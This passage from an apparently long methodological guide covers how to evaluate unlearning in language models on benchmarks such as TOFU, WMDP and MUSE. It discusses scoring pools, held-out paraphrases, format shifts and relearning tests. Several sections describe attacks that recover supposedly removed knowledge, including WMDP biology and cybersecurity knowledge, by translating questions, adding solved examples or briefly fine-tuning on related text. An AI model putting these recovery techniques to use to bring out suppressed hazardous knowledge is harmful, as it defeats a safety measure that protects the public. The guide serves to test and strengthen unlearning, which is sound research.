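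It is best to choose the size of the scoring pool first. At 30% accuracy, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 320 questions, and one of plus or minus 3 points requires about 900. On WMDP biology, a scoring pool of 900 would leave about 370 questions for tuning. The scoring pool should usually get the larger share, because a small tuning pool doesn't bias the reported score. Sondej and Yang's 20% for development is a reasonable starting point if the scoring pool is still large enough after any further splits.

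### Cross-validation over pools

Cross-validation recovers some of the lost precision by holding out each pool in turn. With the five WMDP-Deduped pools, the experimenter unlearns and tunes using four and scores the model on the fifth, then starts again from the original model with a different pool held out. After five rounds, each question has been used once to score a model that was not unlearned or tuned on it. The combined score uses all 785 questions, which narrows the interval at 30% accuracy from ±7.2 to about ±3.2 points.

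The real interval is somewhat wider, because any two rounds share three of their four training pools, so the five models are alike. The method also takes a lot of compute. Settings chosen once on all five pools would already reflect the scoring questions, so the experimenter has to repeat the tuning in every round, and a search over 36 configurations becomes 180 unlearning runs. Deeb and Roger ran only two rounds of their retraining test and put the uncertainty at no more than 5.5 points.

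Cross-validation also evaluates a procedure rather than a particular model. A developer could release one of the five models, but only 157 of the questions could be used to score it. A sixth model unlearned on all the pools might work better, but no unused questions would remain to test it. If the experimenter changes the method after seeing the combined score and reruns the experiment, all 785 questions have been used for tuning.

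### Small pools and coverage

A pool can give a fairly precise estimate and still cover only a small part of what the model should forget. MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, tests for remaining knowledge with 100 questions on the news and 100 on the books. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the forget texts these questions cover. They used software to convert the texts into simple facts, each with two entities and a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School". They counted a fact as covered if both entities appeared in MUSE's questions.

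By this measure, the questions covered 193 of 24,763 facts in the news articles (0.78%) and 2,922 of 41,123 in the books (7.11%). The true coverage is probably lower, because a question can mention two entities without asking how they are related. The totals are also rough, since only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate in a manual check of 100 passages from each collection.

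About a third of the facts in the forget data also appeared in the retain data, so the model was supposed to keep them. Excluding these facts reduced coverage to 0.60% for news and 1.74% for books. Of the book facts that MUSE's questions covered, 84% were also in the retain data. Experimenters should remove facts shared with the retain data before dividing questions into pools, or a model may lose marks for remembering facts it was supposed to keep.

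Low coverage need not make a score misleading if the questions are a random sample, because the width of the interval then depends on how many questions there are and hardly at all on how many facts they represent. MUSE's questions do not seem to be a random sample. Jiang and colleagues generated 69,609 further questions from the news facts and tested a model unlearned by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. The number of answers containing the full reference answer fell by 45% on MUSE's questions, from 33 to 18, but by only 21% on the larger set. A second measure, which checks whether an answer agrees in meaning with the reference, fell by 84% on MUSE's questions and 8% on the larger set.

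With only 100 questions, the gap on the first measure could be due to chance, but the gap on the second is too large. Part of the second gap may come from how the two sets phrase their questions. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that they found up to a thousand times as many cases of remaining knowledge with their set, but it also has about 700 times as many questions. The original model gave the full reference answer to 33% of MUSE's questions and only 7% of theirs.

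With a list of facts like theirs, an experimenter could also build a small, representative pool. They could remove the news facts that appear in the retain data, draw 400 of the rest at random, check that each is accurate, and write one question for each. The questions would cover only about 2% of the facts, but if the model answered 30% of them correctly, that result would estimate its score on the whole list to within about 4.5 points.

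## Testing with reworded questions and other formats

Even a well-chosen pool of questions usually covers each fact in only one wording. Testing with paraphrases that were not used in unlearning or tuning helps show whether a model has lost the fact or only fails on that wording.

### What a held-out paraphrase can show

If a model fails on the original question about Carmen Montenegro's genre but answers rewordings of it correctly more often than guessing would explain, it still has the fact. If it fails on the rewordings too, unlearning has affected more than its response to the original wording. Failure on the rewordings is weaker evidence than success, because a wording that nobody tried might still produce the correct answer.

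A model can fail every rewording of a question and still have the answer in its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that blocks answers by redirecting the model's activations, without removing the facts from its weights. On a small Llama model, original and paraphrased questions gave identical results on every measure, because a gate compares each query with the forget data using embeddings, which place paraphrases close together.

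A paraphrase also gives no evidence about other facts, so the test suits a claim about given facts and not one about a domain.

### Writing and checking the rewordings

1. Write at least one rewording of each question, and preferably three or more. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, reworded TOFU's 400 forget questions with a GPT model. Their prompt told it to change the sentence structure, copy no more than three words in a row and keep the same type of question. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also forbade new facts and hints at the answer. It stored three rewordings per question so that every test used the same ones.
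2. Have a person check that the answer is unchanged.
3. Keep a question only if the original model, before unlearning, answers it correctly in both wordings. Otherwise a wrong answer afterwards may have nothing to do with unlearning. Report how many questions this removes.
4. Keep the rewordings out of the forget data and away from whoever chooses the settings. If they influence a choice, the final score needs new ones.
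5. Record whether the model was right or wrong on each question in both wordings, and report the paired difference.

An example from Choi and colleagues shows why the second step needs a person. The original question asks for an author born in Taipei on "05/11/1991", and the rewording changes the date to "May 11, 1991". But dates in TOFU sometimes put the day first. Another question gives a birthday as 08/09/1956, and its stored answer gives it as the 8th of September. The rewording may therefore have moved the birthday by six months. The city and genre probably still identify the author here, but an automatic similarity check would be unlikely to catch such a mistake. The forget rewordings scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 for similarity in meaning.

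### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter rewords all 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget split, and a checker discards 12 rewordings that changed the meaning. The original model answers 240 of the remaining 388 questions correctly in both wordings. The experimenter then tests the unlearned model and the retrained reference model on those 240.

| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, reworded |
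|---|---|---|
| Original model | 240 | 240 |
| Unlearned model | 12 | 44 |
| Retrained reference model | 14 | 17 |

The unlearned model looks as if it had never learned the facts when it is tested on the original wording. But it gets 27 more of the reworded questions right than the reference model, so it still has at least some of the facts.

The paired results for the unlearned model are 10 questions right in both wordings, 34 right only when reworded, 2 right only in the original wording and 194 wrong in both. With $b = 34$, $c = 2$ and $n = 240$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$, or 13.3 percentage points, and its standard error is

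$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about 9 to 18 points. The real interval is somewhat wider because the questions concern only 20 authors, and a model may remember one author much better than another. Resampling whole authors instead of single questions allows for this.

Some of the 13.3 points could come from the reworded questions being easier to guess. The reference model doesn't contain the facts, so its rise of 3 questions, or 1.3 points, estimates this effect. Subtracting it leaves about 12 points.

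An experimenter who tests several rewordings of each question has to decide how to combine the results. Yüce and colleagues use the average for retain questions and the worst case for forget questions, so a single rewording that recovers the answer counts against the method. The worst case suits a claim that nobody can get the fact out, but each extra rewording also gives the model another chance to guess right. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each wording will be right at least once in five independent attempts 23% of the time. The experimenter therefore needs to test the reference model with the same number of rewordings and score it by the same rule. Sampling many answers to one question, as in *Leak@k*, can also reveal knowledge that a single answer misses, and the reference model then needs the same number of samples and the same scoring rule.

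### When the rewordings are not really held out

Some experimenters enlarge the forget set by having a language model reword each question. If the same model, with the same prompt, also writes the test questions, some may nearly match the training questions. Even if none do, both sets will share that model's typical phrasing. The prompt in *SAUL* turned "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?" into "In which location is the Eiffel Tower situated?" A model trained on such questions could learn to fail on stiff wording and still answer someone who types "where's the eiffel tower".

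Using a different language model for the test set helps, but language models often share a style, so it is better to have people write at least part of it. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their repaired ECO classifier on questions that people had rephrased. The experimenter should also search the two sets for near-duplicates and include some short, casual questions.

Choi and colleagues say that they used their rewordings only for evaluation. Someone who later trains on output from their published prompt could not treat those 400 rewordings as held out.

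### Harder wording or lost knowledge

Rewording can also lower a score without any unlearning. Choi and colleagues tested their original model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on all of TOFU, on both wordings. GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer agreed with the stored one.

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Authors to forget (5% split) | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Retained invented authors | 81.8% | 57.0% |
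| Real authors | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| World facts | 80.3% | 78.6% |

The drop was about 25 points for the invented authors but only 2 to 4 points for real authors and world facts, although the same procedure produced all the rewordings. The new wording is therefore probably not much harder. More likely, the model tied the invented facts to the wording of the single set of question-answer pairs it learned them from, whereas it had seen the real facts in many forms. On TOFU, then, a model knows many facts in only one wording even before any unlearning.

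Models unlearned with BLUR and PDU, two of the methods in the comparison, scored 61.1% and 59.0% on the reworded forget questions. The right comparison for these scores is 61.5%, so almost nothing changed. Comparing them with 86.0% would wrongly suggest substantial forgetting. The other methods with reported results scored below 5%, so their effect carried over to new wordings. SAUL scored 0.1% on the original questions and 1.1% on the rewordings.

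The retrained reference model is also needed to interpret low scores. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models on TOFU's 400 forget questions with rephrased, indirect and extraction-style prompts. After NPO, no answer counted as a success under exact matching, but the average ROUGE score was 0.268. Yu and colleagues conclude that exact matching can miss partial recovery, which is true in general. However, their reference model, which never saw the facts, scored 0.386 on the original questions. If the two ROUGE scores are comparable, 0.268 reflects shared sentence templates and is no sign of recovery. Their own method scored 0.043, which is even further from the reference model's score.

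WMDP has no retrained reference model, but an experimenter can still test the original model on the reworded questions. The experimenter can also reword retain questions, such as those in MMLU, in the same way to measure how much accuracy falls on material the model should not have forgotten.

### The tenfold rise

Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple changes to a question can raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried 25 ways of changing the questions, including filler text, a poem, a conversation, plainer vocabulary and translation into 11 languages. In 17 further tests, they put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or marketing, before the real one.

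Both tenfold rises occurred with LLMU on Llama, when the questions were translated. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions it answered.

| Model and questions | Test | Correct, all questions | Share answered | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | Original | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% |
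| | Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Original | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% |
| | Farsi | 17.8% | 38% | 46.8% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | Original | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% |
| | Five solved maths questions | 21.3% | 70% | 30.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | Original | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% |
| | Hindi | 29.3% | 91% | 32.1% |

*WMDP results for the most effective of the 42 tests.*

The rise came mostly from the models answering more questions. When the LLMU model answered, it was right less often in Hindi than in English. Still, 48.6% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so this model had biology knowledge that the English questions did not bring out.

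The evidence against RMU is much weaker. In their best tests, RMU models were right on only 30–32% of the questions they answered. The Zephyr model released by Li and colleagues scored 31.2% under WMDP's usual scoring, which never counts a question as unanswered. Translating the questions into Hindi doubled its score in Doshi and Stickland's test, but the doubled score was still no higher than 31.2%.

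The way they chose the models also made large rises likely. They tried settings and checkpoints until accuracy fell below 20%, while limiting the loss of general ability. A score below 20% is worse than guessing, so this rule tends to select models that often fail to answer. Almost anything that gets such a model to answer will raise its score. Picking the best of 42 tests also inflates the result, but on 1,273 questions by at most about 3 points on average, compared with a rise of 34.

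Doshi and Stickland do not report the original models' accuracy on the changed questions, so the gap between 48.6% in Hindi and the original Llama's 71.0% in English could reflect lost knowledge or weaker Hindi.

### Changing the format

Switching formats, for example from continuing a story to answering a quiz, changes a test more than rewording its questions does. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a Llama-2-7B chat model that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned it on text that replaced the books' names and terms with generic content. GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of passages for signs that it knew the books, and the unlearned model scored 77% lower on this "familiarity" measure than the original.

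Lynch and colleagues then gave both models 1,239 trivia questions. The gap between the models shrank greatly when they chose between two answers, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when they wrote short answers. Both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the reversal.

Lynch and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary, which it doesn't need to choose A or B. This explanation fits the two-choice results but not the short answers, many of which presumably require a name from the books. They also note that the training targeted story text rather than question answering, which accounts for both results.

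*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this weakness "form-dependent bias" and reports it for methods tested on RWKU. However, unlearning with text in one format can also lower accuracy on questions in another. Deeb and Roger used GPT-4o to turn multiple-choice questions into plain statements, unlearned on the statements and tested with the questions. Both RMU and gradient difference substantially lowered accuracy, although retraining on other facts later restored most of the lost accuracy.

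Deeb and Roger also varied the format of the forget data on WMDP-Deduped, allowing a drop of at most 5% in retain accuracy. Plain text gave the best balance across methods. Gradient difference worked best when the forget data and the test were both multiple choice and the loss covered only the answer. That set-up also makes it easiest for a model to lower its score by learning to avoid the right option. RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget text was on the same subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Deeb and Roger cautiously infer that RMU's effect generalises further. This fits RMU's large effect on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which overlap little with the forget texts.

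A low score in a second format can also mean that the model is broken. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%. When the models wrote their own answers, 2% of NPO's responses and 16% of RMU's implied the right answer, compared with 70% for the original model.

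NPO seems to have removed more, but the answer Fan and colleagues print for it just repeats the string "@nate", and its MMLU accuracy was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU. RMU's 16% does not establish that knowledge remained, because the free-answer prompt in the printed example still lists the four options, and a model that copied one at random would be right 25% of the time. ELM, a method that trains a model to respond like a novice, left 38%, which is harder to attribute to guessing.

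*ShadowBench* (2026) compares direct questions, which name the person to forget, with indirect ones that test associations. On Qwen3-8B, NPO reduced the ROUGE score on direct questions from 0.31 to 0.11, while accuracy on indirect questions fell from 100% to 65%. But accuracy on the benchmark's sanity check also fell, from 100% to 76%, so general damage to the model may explain much of the drop on indirect questions. On Llama-3-8B, the forgetting was not selective, since accuracy fell to about the same level on the indirect questions (35%) and the sanity check (36.5%).

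### Which scores detect knowledge

Dorna and colleagues, who use paraphrased TOFU questions in their own evaluations, cite the tenfold rise as a reason to distrust scores on the original questions. They also tested whether each metric distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that don't. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget split, presented in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and another 30 on similar data without those facts.

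They summarise each metric by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A metric that ranks the models at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly has an AUC of 1. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs to compare.

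| Metric | AUC | Pairs in the right order, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 855 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 828 |
| ROUGE on paraphrases | 0.89 | 801 |
| Probability of the stored answer | 0.82 | 738 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 711 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 639 |

Using paraphrases raised the AUC of ROUGE from 0.79 to 0.89. With so few models, the standard errors are about 0.06 and 0.04, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Dorna and colleagues' "paraphrased probability" metric uses a reworded answer with the original question. It was the worst of the 12 metrics at detecting knowledge but the most robust to relearning. Researchers who report a "paraphrased" score should therefore state whether they reworded the question or the answer.

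None of these 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the test measures how well a metric detects knowledge in models not trained to hide it. A metric could do well on this test but still miss knowledge in a model that has learned to fail on particular questions. Dorna and colleagues could test for this by adding models that know the facts but have learned to refuse the original questions. A metric based on held-out paraphrases should rank those models alongside the others that know the facts.

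## Testing by relearning

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on material that doesn't contain the test answers, then checks whether the model gives answers that rewording the questions failed to bring out. If unlearning only suppressed the answers, this training can bring them back, but it can't restore answers the model has lost.

The test works only if the fine-tuning data does not teach the model the answers again. If the model is fine-tuned on facts about other forgotten authors and then names Carmen Montenegro's genre more often than it would by guessing, the answer was probably still in its weights.

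Some early relearning tests did not clearly separate recovering an answer from learning it. Lynch and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter model on the first three books of the series. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that those books contain direct answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. Other researchers counted the training steps a model needed to recover. Deeb and Roger object that this count has no baseline, because nobody knows how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge and how many would indicate new learning.

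They start instead from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 (it was 1948). If a method has removed the answer, the weights should not differ in any predictable way from those it would have left if the true year had been 1949. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate what remains by trying to get it out.

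### Retraining on some facts and scoring others

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help to answer one another, and divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. For Deeb and Roger, $T$ consists of four pools of 157 facts (628 in all) and $V$ of a fifth.
2. Unlearn $T$ and $V$ together. They used plain statements of the facts, and set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by at most 5%.
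3. Retrain the unlearned model on $T$, this time as multiple-choice questions with their answers.
4. Score it on $V$, which it has not seen since unlearning.
5. Retrain the original model on $T$ in the same way and score it on $V$ too.
6. Divide the first score by the second:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

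Retraining on $T$ can affect $V$ because the unlearning method treated both groups the same way. If it trained the model to withhold both, retraining the model to answer $T$ should also make it less likely to withhold $V$. The model cannot learn the facts in $V$ from those in $T$, so the experimenter can retrain on hundreds of facts without revealing the answers to $V$. If the facts were related, the experimenter would have to use only a few examples or risk leakage.

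The original model is retrained on the same 628 multiple-choice questions because this training may improve any model's score on another 157. Comparing the retrained unlearned model with an original that had not been retrained would make that improvement look like recovered knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also write down what a developer should aim for:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\big]$$

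In the formula, the developer unlearns both groups of facts from a model with weights $\theta$. An attacker who knows only $T$ then changes the model in any way that might help, and the experimenter scores it on $V$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over random ways of dividing the facts. The attacker tries to maximize this average, and the best unlearning method $U^*$ is the one that keeps the maximum lowest. An experiment can try only some of the possible attacks, and Deeb and Roger try retraining.

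### What the ratio corrects and what it leaves in

Deeb and Roger choose the learning rate and number of passes that score best on $V$, so they use the same questions for tuning and scoring. One argument for this is that the formula is defined by the strongest attack. But the best score in a search is partly luck, which here makes the unlearning method look worse than it is.

Dividing by the original model's score removes only part of the error, because Deeb and Roger also take that score from the best run. If the true scores are 25% for the unlearned model and 90% for the original, and picking the best run adds five points to each, the recovery rate rises from 28% to 32%. An error of this size could not produce a high recovery rate where there was no recovery, but it could matter in a close comparison between methods. An experimenter with enough facts can avoid it by retraining on three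 pools, choosing the settings on a fourth and scoring once on a fifth.

The example also reveals a more basic limitation. A model that has lost every fact still guesses a quarter of the answers, so its recovery rate is 28% rather than zero. To put the scale right, the experimenter needs a third model, one that never learned the facts, retrained on $T$ like the others. With $A$ for accuracy on $V$ after retraining,

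$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

The recovered share is 0% for a model that behaves as if it had never learned the facts and 100% for one that behaves as if it had never unlearned them. If the unlearned, original and reference models score 50%, 80% and 30%, the recovery rate is 63% but the recovered share is 40%.

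The reference model's score also reflects any reteaching. If $T$ reveals some answers in $V$, or the answer options contain clues that a model can learn to use, that score will rise. WMDP has no reference model, and using a random guesser's 25% instead makes recovery look larger than it is, because WMDP's answer options contain such clues.

### Facts from pretraining

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B. They tried RMU, gradient difference, and a method called random incorrect answer, which trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. Three of their four datasets contain facts the model learned in pretraining: WMDP-Deduped, MMLU questions, and the years of major twentieth-century events.

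On all three, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of what the methods appeared to remove was still in the weights. Correcting for guessing lowers this rate a little. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored about 70%, which is 83% of the original's margin over chance.

On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, which made the model useless, and retraining still recovered the forgotten years. The limit on damage to the retain questions therefore does not explain the result. Retraining also recovered most of the accuracy on WMDP-Deduped that had been lost by the unlearned Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues, which rules out the possibility that Deeb and Roger had just applied RMU badly. RMU's near-chance scores on WMDP are therefore evidence that the model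 stopped using the knowledge, not that the knowledge was removed.

In a different experiment, Deeb and Roger checked whether the test can find knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. They used other birthdays as the retain set so that the model would hide only the chosen ones. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forget birthdays to 83%.

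This is a useful positive control, and other relearning studies would benefit from one. If a test cannot recover facts that were deliberately left in place, its failure to recover other facts is weak evidence that they were removed. The control is somewhat artificial, though, because ordinary unlearning is not limited to one half of the layers.

### The birthday dataset and its duplicates

Deeb and Roger had to teach the model their fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, by fine-tuning. The recovery rate on it was below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answer, but high after RMU. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a rate of 35% corresponds to knowing about 13% of the birthdays and guessing the rest. The first two methods seem to have removed most of this information, or at least made it unrecoverable by this test.

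The first version of the paper reported instead that retraining did recover the birthdays. This agreed with the results on the other three datasets, so nobody had a reason to look further. A conference reviewer then asked whether any names occurred twice. A few did, with different birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had not intended. When they replaced the duplicates with new names and reran the experiment, recovery after the two methods largely disappeared.

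The duplicates may have changed how the model stored the birthdays or how it unlearned them. Leakage from $T$ to $V$ is an unlikely explanation, since a duplicate would have taught the model the wrong year. Counting how often each name occurs would have revealed the duplicates in a few seconds.

The correction also changed the paper's advice. Deeb and Roger now recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from pretraining, because results on fine-tuned facts may make a method look more robust than it is.

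### Why fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. Their data can't show whether this is true, because the birthdays differ from the other datasets in more than where the model learned them. They are also invented, random and unconnected to anything else it knows, and an isolated fact might be easier to remove wherever the model learned it. However, the year of a historical event is also a fairly isolated fact, and the model recovered those years.

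Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, which introduces DUAL, a benchmark of 28,600 real facts from the public database Wikidata, labelled by how well known they are. They compared unlearning applied directly to a pretrained model with unlearning after an extra round of fine-tuning on the facts to be forgotten. With the extra round, forgetting was smoother, tuning was more stable, and retention of other knowledge was 10–50% higher. Direct unlearning was unstable and prone to relearning or to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model also loses much that it was meant to keep.

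These facts are real in both conditions, so the difference cannot be due to invented facts. Pretrained facts may still be removable, and fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove, since RMU failed on the birthdays as well. But a good relearning result on TOFU, where all the facts come from fine-tuning, is weak evidence about WMDP, where none do. Researchers who fine-tune the model on the forget data before a WMDP experiment also make the task easier and should report it.

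An experimenter who wants to test knowledge learned in pretraining and have a proper control could use Hubble, a set of models from 2025. Its developers pretrained some models on data that included the text to be forgotten, and others on data without it. The models trained without the text provide the reference that WMDP lacks.

### Retraining on part of the forget set

In the SHRED paper, Hu and colleagues tested relearning on TOFU's 10% split by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 question-answer pairs for 200 steps. As a control, they did the same with the retrained reference model, which had not been trained on any of the 400. The score is the average probability a model gives to the stored answers to the forget questions, so a rise means the model is recovering the answers.

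| Model | Rise in score | Rise minus that of the reference | Smallest possible average rise on the other 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

*The last column assumes that the score includes the 40 training pairs and that their answers rose from probability 0 to 1.*

The reference model, which serves as the control, rose by 0.05 although it had nothing to recover, so that much comes from the 40 pairs themselves. With that 0.05 subtracted, SHRED rose by 0.10, about a quarter as much as NPO and a sixth as much as RMU.

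The 40 pairs were probably among the questions scored, since Hu and colleagues define the score over the forget questions and do not mention leaving out the 40. Learning those pairs perfectly could add up to 0.10 to an average over 400. The overlap therefore cannot explain the results for NPO and RMU, which must have recovered a great deal about pairs that were not in the retraining data. SHRED's result is less clear, because its score on the other 360 pairs could have risen by anything from 0.06 to about 0.17, while the reference model's could have risen by as much as 0.06. Scoring the 360 separately would have settled the question with no extra work. Retraining on all 20 pairs about each of two authors and scoring the other 18 authors would be better still, because learning one fact about an author can help with another fact about the same author.

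The versions of NPO and RMU in this test also seem to differ from those in the paper's main comparison. Hu and colleagues write that both scored near zero before relearning, but in the main comparison NPO scores 0.29 and RMU scores 0.82 on the same measure. RMU's score could not have risen by 0.67 from 0.82, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The relearning test must have used a more strongly unlearned version of RMU, so it would be a mistake to combine the two sets of results as if they described one model.

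Dorna and colleagues go further and retrain on the forget set itself. Every scoring question is then also a training question, and only the comparison with the reference model gives the result any meaning. If $m^a$ is a score before relearning and $m^b$ the score afterwards, they calculate

$$r = \frac{m^a_{\text{ret}} - m^b_{\text{ret}}}{m^a_{\text{unl}} - m^b_{\text{unl}}}, \qquad R = \min(r, 1)$$

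where "ret" stands for the retrained reference model and "unl" for the unlearned one. If the reference model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, $R$ is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model learned the material no faster than a model new to it.

For ROUGE, $R$ was 0.48. This figure is a rating of the metric, not the share of knowledge that a model recovered. It is based on the unlearned models, from a collection of about 400, that had kept most of their utility and looked unlearned by ROUGE. A value of 0.48 corresponds to such a model gaining about twice as much from relearning as the reference model did. A low ROUGE score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become like one that never saw the data. The truth ratio did slightly worse, at 0.43, and extraction strength did better, at 0.68.

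In both studies, measuring gains can make a model that has only relearned grammar appear to have recovered hidden knowledge. For example, the reference model might start at a ROUGE score of 0.40, because its sentences resemble the stored answers, and reach 0.60 after relearning. An unlearned model that retains no knowledge of the forget data and answers forget questions with gibberish might start at 0.05 and also reach 0.60. The reference model gains 0.20 and the unlearned model gains 0.55, so $R$ is 0.36, even though the unlearned model has only relearned to write grammatical answers. Dorna and colleagues discard models whose general utility fell by more than 20%, but a model can produce gibberish only on the forget questions. Comparing the final scores, as the recovered share does, avoids the problem.

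### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues asked whether a model could recover forgotten answers from related text that does not contain them, which they call *benign relearning*. In their TOFU experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors. They chose one book by each author, removed every question-answer pair that mentioned it, and retrained the model on a sample of the remaining pairs. They then tested whether the model would produce the missing title.

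The author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to complete the pair of titles, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After retraining on examples that mentioned only the first book, it gave the second title correctly. In a similar experiment with Harry Potter, the retraining text excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", but the retrained model still named her.

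A model is very unlikely to guess a full title, so these successes are good evidence that the titles were still in the weights. The success rate exceeded 70% in both experiments, but only when Hu, Fu and colleagues had stopped the unlearning early. Those high rates are not very surprising, since the models had not moved far from the original. The more unlearning steps they took, the harder the names were to recover. Longer retraining did not always raise the success rate, which fell after 40 steps on TOFU.

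Their experiment on WMDP is harder to interpret. They picked 15 test questions, had a GPT model write general background on the same subjects, and made sure that the text did not directly answer any test question. Because the subjects came from test questions, they were not independent of the test. The retrained models then wrote free answers to 70 questions, and a language model scored the answers. In a printed example, the score falls from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returns to 8 after retraining, but it rates how relevant an answer is, and the unlearned answer is mostly broken fragments. Some of the rise may mean only that the model could write sentences again.

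In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) question whether training on related text restores forgotten knowledge because of its subject matter. In an earlier benchmark, models recovered more when the text was closer to the forgotten subject. But the collections of text differed in size, so one pass through each gave the models different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each collection and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books. However, they measured recovery by ROUGE overlap with the original model's answers, which rises when a model returns to its old sentence patterns as well as when it recovers facts.

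The experiment on TOFU is cleaner. The target questions give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and the second contained questions in the same form about different authors. An answer counted as a success only if it gave the exact full name.

Retraining on questions in the same form consistently recovered more names than retraining on questions about the same authors, whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the questions about the same authors recovered no names, however long it lasted, even though that set contained the names. One of its pairs states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, the same fact that the target question tests in the opposite direction. The questions in the same form contained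 none of the target names, but retraining on them recovered those names within a few updates.

A search for shared names would have flagged the first set as leaking the answers and passed the second. Designers of relearning tests still need to check the retraining data for the answers, but the form of the data also determines whether the test can detect anything. If a model recovers nothing after retraining on encyclopedia text, it may still hold the facts. Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning on several rewordings of each forget question made recovery much harder. Experimenters who do this need to test with different rewordings.

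It is still unclear why a model recovers facts that the retraining data does not contain. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning can make the answers improbable while leaving the internal structure from the original training intact, and that related text can strengthen this structure again. The theory covers only facts that a model learned by fine-tuning, which limits its use for WMDP.

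### When the test adds information

A model can also improve on questions about facts it never knew. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of these facts to recover.

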